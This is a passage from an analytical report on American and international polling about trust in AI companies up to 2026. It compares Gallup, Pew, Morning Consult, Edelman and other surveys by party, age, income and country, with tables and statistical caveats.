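Two weeks later, opinion of AI seemed to be improving. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in a survey from 1 to 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Net favourability rose from −9 to +1, even though the Medicare story broke between the two surveys.

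If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely move the net figure by more than eight points or so, so the rise was probably real. But it looks more like a recovery from an unusually low September than new enthusiasm. Republicans went from −1 to +15 and men aged 55 and over from −10 to +12, which put both groups within two points of their December 2025 figures.

A few weeks before the October survey, President Trump hosted AI executives at a summit and argued that companies should regulate themselves. This may have reassured his supporters, but Navigator Research, which points out the timing, did not test that explanation. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about the order Trump signed to rename AI "Super Intelligence".

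The two results are compatible because Reuters/Ipsos asked whether companies had done enough to prevent harm, while Navigator asked how people felt about AI. Someone who likes a chatbot and uses it every week can still think its maker is careless. In Navigator's October survey, 56% of Americans said they used AI at least weekly, seven points more than in December. About a third of people with an unfavourable view of AI still used it.

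Other polls from those weeks also suggest that warmer feelings towards AI did not mean more confidence in the companies.

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
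- Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October that eight in ten wanted humans to keep AI under control.

None of these questions was specifically about OpenAI, and many respondents may not have had the company in mind. In Navigator's October survey, after the boycott, the break-ins and a public rebuke from a foreign prime minister, 65% of Americans were still unfamiliar with Sam Altman, while 22% viewed him unfavourably and 13% favourably. Amodei, whose company had gained many users by refusing the Pentagon, was unknown to 83%, and twice as many people viewed him unfavourably as favourably.

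## What repeated surveys show about trust in AI companies up to late 2026

The polls of autumn 2026 mostly compared opinion over a few weeks or months. Surveys that have repeated the same question for several years can better show whether trust in AI companies fell after earlier controversies and whether it recovered.

### The main surveys

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans each spring since 2023, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The survey sampled 5,458 adults in 2023 (Bentley-Gallup, 2023) and 5,835 in 2024 (Gallup, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In 2025, 31% of 3,007 adults had some trust or a lot, ten points more than in 2023 (Gallup, 2025). By May 2026 the share had fallen to 27% (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Given Gallup's margins of error, chance alone could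 produce a change of nearly four points, so the four-point fall is barely distinguishable from chance. The earlier rise was much too large to be chance.

Gallup's question is about businesses in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of their bank or employer. The Pew Research Center asks about companies that develop AI. In its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024.

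Each year, Ipsos asks people in several countries whether they agree with the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises the results. The countries surveyed have changed over the years, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Edelman, a public relations firm, surveys trust in institutions every year. For *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), it surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports a three-point fall in trust in technology companies. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about AI itself and found that 58% had little or no trust in it.

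| Survey | What it measures | Latest sample | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 3,270 US adults, May 2026 | 21% (2023), 23% (2024), 31% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | 59% (2024), 59% (2026) |
| Morning Consult | Average net trust in ten AI brands | 700 to 5,000 US adults per brand each month | 6.2 (January 2025), 12.1 (October 2025), 8.5 (April 2026) |
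| Ipsos | Trust companies that use AI to protect personal data | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, spring 2025 | 50% (2023), 47% (2024), 48% (2025) |
| Edelman | Trust in technology companies | 33,938 people in 28 countries, autumn 2025 | Down 3 points in a year |
| YouGov | Little or no trust in AI | US adults, February 2026 | 58% |

Question wording strongly affects survey results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys of attitudes to AI. Only 9% gave the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which both offered a middle option. In a Quinnipiac poll where nearly everyone took a side, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

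Pew has also asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% that year to 52% in June 2026, though Pew changed the question's introduction after 2021. The question measures worry about AI, which people can feel without blaming any company.

### Morning Consult's ten brands

Morning Consult tracks individual brands, so its figures are the most useful for judging particular controversies. Average net trust in ten AI brands nearly doubled between January and October 2025, from 6.2 points to 12.1, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The fall is probably real, because averaging ten scores reduces random error. The yearly changes that Laughlin gives for the ten brands average −1.4 points, which implies a score of about 10 in April 2025. Americans therefore trusted these brands slightly less in April 2026 than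 a year earlier, but more than in January 2025.

The table covers nine of the brands. The tenth, Apple Intelligence, gained 1.2 points over the year.

| Brand | Net trust, March and April 2026 | Change, April 2025 to April 2026 | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 23 | +6.0 | 47% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 21 | −0.6 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 9 | −2.2 | 44% |
| Anthropic | 8 | +1.4 | 73% |
| Meta AI | 8 | −5.0 | 32% |
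| Perplexity | 8 | −5.4 | 68% |
| Character.AI | 6 | −2.5 | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | −1.5 | 68% |
| xAI | About −2 | −5.5 | 80% |

xAI lost the most trust, in a year that included the scandal over Grok's images (December 2025 to January 2026). The other nine brands lost about one point on average, so xAI's extra loss was roughly 4.5 points. But Perplexity, an AI search company that had no scandal on that scale, lost almost as much. Most Americans also had no opinion of xAI, so part of its fall may consist of bad first impressions, and some people may have been reacting to Elon Musk's politics.

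OpenAI's score fell over a year that included the Raine lawsuit (August 2025) and the Pentagon deal (February 2026), but the drop is too small to interpret. Even if Morning Consult had its maximum of 5,000 respondents at both dates, chance could move the score by almost three points, so the true change could be anything from a very small gain to a loss of about five points.

The two most trusted brands, Gemini and Copilot, belong to companies with a long history of AI controversies. Google had the Royal Free deal (2015), Bard's error (2023) and Gemini's images (2024), while Microsoft had Tay (2016) and Bing's hostile chatbot (2023). These incidents did not stop the two brands from leading the table in 2026, but they may still have reduced trust. Laughlin's average starts in January 2025, after all of these incidents, and Gemini might score even higher if its images had never made the news.

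A familiar parent company may have helped, but familiarity is not enough. Meta is as familiar as any of these companies, and Meta AI is the only brand in the table that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about, yet its net trust is about a third of Gemini's. Whether people already like the parent's other products probably matters more. Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind in Japan, and Laughlin thinks this has helped Gemini there. But ChatGPT has the same net trust in Japan as Gemini, without a parent that people have known for decades.

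The table also favors Gemini and Copilot over OpenAI because it compares products with a company. OpenAI's product, ChatGPT, scored only five points below Gemini and three below Copilot in the United States.

### Trust and the dates of the controversies

If controversies were the main influence on trust, it should not have risen while they were accumulating.

| Period | Change in trust among Americans | Controversies in the period |
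|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2025 | Up from 21% to 31% (Gallup) | Gemini's images, February 2024; Scarlett Johansson's complaint, May 2024; the Garcia lawsuit, October 2024 |
| January to October 2025 | Up from 6.2 to 12.1 points (Morning Consult) | The Raine lawsuit, August 2025 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Down from 12.1 to 8.5 points (Morning Consult) | Grok's images, December 2025 to January 2026; OpenAI's Pentagon deal, February 2026 |

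Gallup began its 2024 survey about ten weeks after Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Trust in businesses to use AI was two points higher than the year before. A yearly survey can miss a dip that lasts a month or two, and trust might have risen faster without the scandal. But these figures show no sign of the lasting damage that the trust asymmetry would predict.

The drop in trust after October 2025 fits the controversies better. Laughlin notes that it coincided with several kinds of bad news, including mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, the spread of deepfakes, and layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI. None of these surveys measured how much of this news people saw, so the effects of the scandals and the layoffs cannot be separated in the national average.

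Neither series covers the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, since Gallup's latest survey was in May and Laughlin's figures end in April.

### Jobs

Gallup also asks whether AI will reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years and whether it does more harm than good.

| Year | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Think AI will reduce jobs | Think AI does more harm than good |
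|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 75% | 40% |
| 2024 | 23% | 75% | 31% |
| 2025 | 31% | 73% | 31% |
| 2026 | 27% | 79% | 39% |

Fear for jobs may explain some of the recent fall in trust, but it doesn't explain the eight-point rise between 2024 and 2025, when job fears barely changed.

In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while their trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%. This group makes up about a fifth of American adults, so it accounts for roughly half of the national fall in trust. Trust among older adults fell by only two or three points on average, even though the share expecting fewer jobs rose by nine points among people aged 45 to 59. If worry about jobs were the whole explanation, trust among older adults would probably have fallen further.

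Young people have other reasons for distrust. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) quotes Marco Marabelli, a professor there, on the environmental impact of data centres as well as career worries. Young adults may also have paid more attention to the lawsuits over chatbots and teenage suicide, but Gallup did not ask about those cases.

### Party politics

The overall share of people with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59% in Pew's surveys between 2024 and February 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Both groups had lived through the same controversies, so the controversies alone cannot explain why only one group became more trusting. OpenAI's Pentagon deal cannot explain the split either, because Pew finished its survey four days before OpenAI announced the deal.

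A change of government is a more likely cause. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry, which may have reassured Republicans and worried Democrats. In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' average net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

The partisan gap differs between AI developers in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking of America's most visible companies. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Trump administration over its Pentagon contract, had a gap of only one point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

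That is a surprisingly high rank for a company most Americans have no opinion about. Harris presumably relied mainly on people who knew Anthropic, and they seem to like it. As more people hear of the company, its rank could change a lot even without a new controversy.

In Gallup's survey, trust fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, although they remained the most trusting group. This pattern may come from Gallup's question about businesses in general, or from Republicans' own worries about jobs. Either way, partisanship does not explain all of the decline in trust.

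### Distrust of company leaders

CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine AI leaders to act responsibly. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reports that a majority distrusted each of them. Distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp. However, the respondents were young, according to TechSpot, and young Americans trust AI companies less than most other age groups do.

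Distrust of a company's leader is also a poor predictor of trust in its products. About three-quarters of these young people distrusted Sundar Pichai, whose company, Google, has the most trusted AI brand in the United States. About as many distrusted Dario Amodei, although his company, Anthropic, ranked far above OpenAI in the Harris poll.

In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey of adults, 12% called the leaders of AI companies generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies. Most respondents chose neither statement. Complaints about what the companies do were more common: 39% said people had used AI products to spread misinformation, 38% that the products threatened jobs, and 33% that the companies collected and misused personal data. Controversies may have contributed to the complaints about misinformation and data, but the survey did not ask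 how respondents had formed these views.

### Distrust of business in general

Americans' views of business as a whole have changed in almost the same way as their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who said businesses had a positive impact on people's lives rose from 55% in 2022 to 65% in 2025, then fell to 61% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose ten points and then fell four, although that series started in 2023.

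Gallup also asks how much people trust businesses to act in society's best interest. The share expressing trust fell from 43% to 41% between 2025 and 2026. If that drop reflects a general loss of trust in business, only about two of the four points lost on AI are specific to AI, and a change that small could easily be chance.

Other surveys also suggest that distrust of AI companies is part of a wider distrust. Edelman's three-point fall in trust in technology companies came as trust fell in nearly every other kind of institution it covers, including health care and education. In Morning Consult's survey, Americans trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly slightly more than they trusted large technology companies (−14 against −18), and much more than the federal government (−28). In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that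 three in five people have an unfavourable view of AI companies, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

The income gap supports the same conclusion. Among Americans earning at least $100,000, net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was +11, compared with −22 among those earning under $50,000. Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026) reports that the United States also has the widest income gap in general trust of any country in its survey, which suggests that people on low incomes would doubt large institutions even without an AI scandal.

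In 2026, Americans were 14 points less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly than to trust them to act in society's best interest, a gap that general distrust alone does not explain. Controversies may account for part of it, but so may unfamiliarity with AI, fear for jobs, or the different standards in the two questions.

### Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans

The lowest figure for trust in AI companies comes from a survey paid for by Anthropic, itself an AI company. In the survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, and 19% state and local government (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025.

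Anthropic asked who should have a say over AI, while Gallup asked whether businesses would use it responsibly, so the gap between Anthropic's 15% and Gallup's 31% is not a sign that trust had collapsed. Someone may think Google makes careful products and still not want it to decide how society uses AI.

Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. But it did have an interest in the rest of the survey, which found that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI. Anthropic promotes its proposal for mandatory safety testing in the same announcement, so the choice of questions is more likely to be biased than the answers.

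The large sample allows comparisons between states and reduces random error, but it does not correct any bias in who joins the YouGov online panel from which respondents were recruited. Roser left out surveys of panels that anyone can join because they can give badly biased results. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, so this one may become more valuable later as a measurement from before the controversies of 2026.

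### Why English-speaking countries trust ChatGPT less

In Morning Consult's spring 2026 data, ChatGPT's net trust averaged 9.7 points across the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the average for the other 24 countries. Newspapers around the world covered ChatGPT's controversies, so that coverage alone does not explain the difference.

How much people trust institutions in general explains the differences between countries better than language does. English is an official language in Nigeria and India, where trust in ChatGPT is highest, but trust is about as low in Sweden and the Netherlands as in Britain. The table compares ChatGPT's scores with the general trust index from Edelman (2026) for countries near the top and bottom of that index.

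| Country | Edelman's general trust index | ChatGPT's net trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 72 | 80.4 |
| India | 74 | 72.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 73 | 55.2 |
| Indonesia | 73 | 54.8 |
| South Korea | 46 | 47.1 |
| Spain | 45 | 35.8 |
| Germany | 44 | 21.8 |
| Japan | 38 | 21.0 |
| France | 42 | 19.9 |
| United States | 47 | 18.0 |
| Britain | 44 | 11.2 |

ChatGPT averages 66 points in the four countries with high general trust and 25 in the other seven. In Fortune (2025), Richard Edelman, who runs the Edelman firm, attributes the fear of AI in developed economies to jobs lost through globalisation and to the damage that COVID-19 and disinformation did to trust in leaders and experts. Both the job losses and the damage to trust began before ChatGPT existed.

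Even so, the United States and Britain score about 14 points lower on average than the other five low-trust countries. Americans are also the least likely of any country's respondents in the Ipsos survey to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% do, compared with 76% in Indonesia and an average of 54%. Ipsos has found that people's nervousness about AI is related to their trust in their government to regulate it, which makes sense because people who expect a regulator to step in have less reason to worry about a company's mistakes.

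Expectations about jobs probably matter too. According to Stanford HAI, over 60% of people in Nigeria, India and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected the opposite. Japan does not fit the pattern, because most people there were also optimistic about jobs but trusted ChatGPT only slightly more than Americans did.

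News coverage could still account for some of the remaining gap. Most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are American, and readers in Canada or Australia can follow them without translation. Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust fell in the United States, Canada and Australia, but it rose by 4.6 points in Britain, where people could read the same stories. It also rose by 11 points in Indonesia, where the government had blocked Grok in January 2026, so the Grok scandal evidently did not turn Indonesians against ChatGPT.

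Some of the difference between countries may come from the samples. Stanford HAI warns that another international survey's online samples in poorer countries contain too many young, urban and educated people. But age alone cannot explain the gap, because net trust in ChatGPT was 72 points among Nigerians aged 65 and over, compared with 26 in the most trusting American age group.

### Why people use AI they don't trust

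The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Morning Consult, and kept rising after trust in AI brands began to fall. Pew found a similar rise, from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but no change in overall confidence in AI companies. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% have tried a major AI tool at least once.

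One reason people use AI tools they don't trust is that they can check the answers. In Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, two in three users said they did not trust the tools, and only 29% said they trusted AI enough not to check its work. Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots in Pew's survey (42% of adults), while 20% ask for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. People don't need much trust to ask a casual question, because a wrong answer does little harm.

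In Morning Consult's survey, Americans' net trust in their own ability to use AI responsibly was +16, which was 30 points higher than their trust in AI companies. They expected AI to be good for health care and their daily lives over the next five years, but bad for privacy and democracy.

People don't always freely choose to use AI. Among Americans with jobs, 38% use chatbots for work, and some of their employers may require it. Pew also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear even when users haven't asked for them.

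In Anthropic's survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies, and every other institution in the questionnaire, more than other people did. This is probably because trusting people adopted chatbots first, and sceptics followed once the tools became hard to avoid. If use itself built trust, the rapid growth in use since 2024 should have raised trust much more than it did.

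New users may even add to measured distrust. People who don't use AI are about 20 percentage points more likely than users to have no opinion of a given AI brand. Those who start using a chatbot often form an opinion of its maker, and some of these opinions are bad. In Britain, where more people are also using AI, 20% of adults told YouGov that their trust in it had increased over the past year, and 24% said it had decreased.
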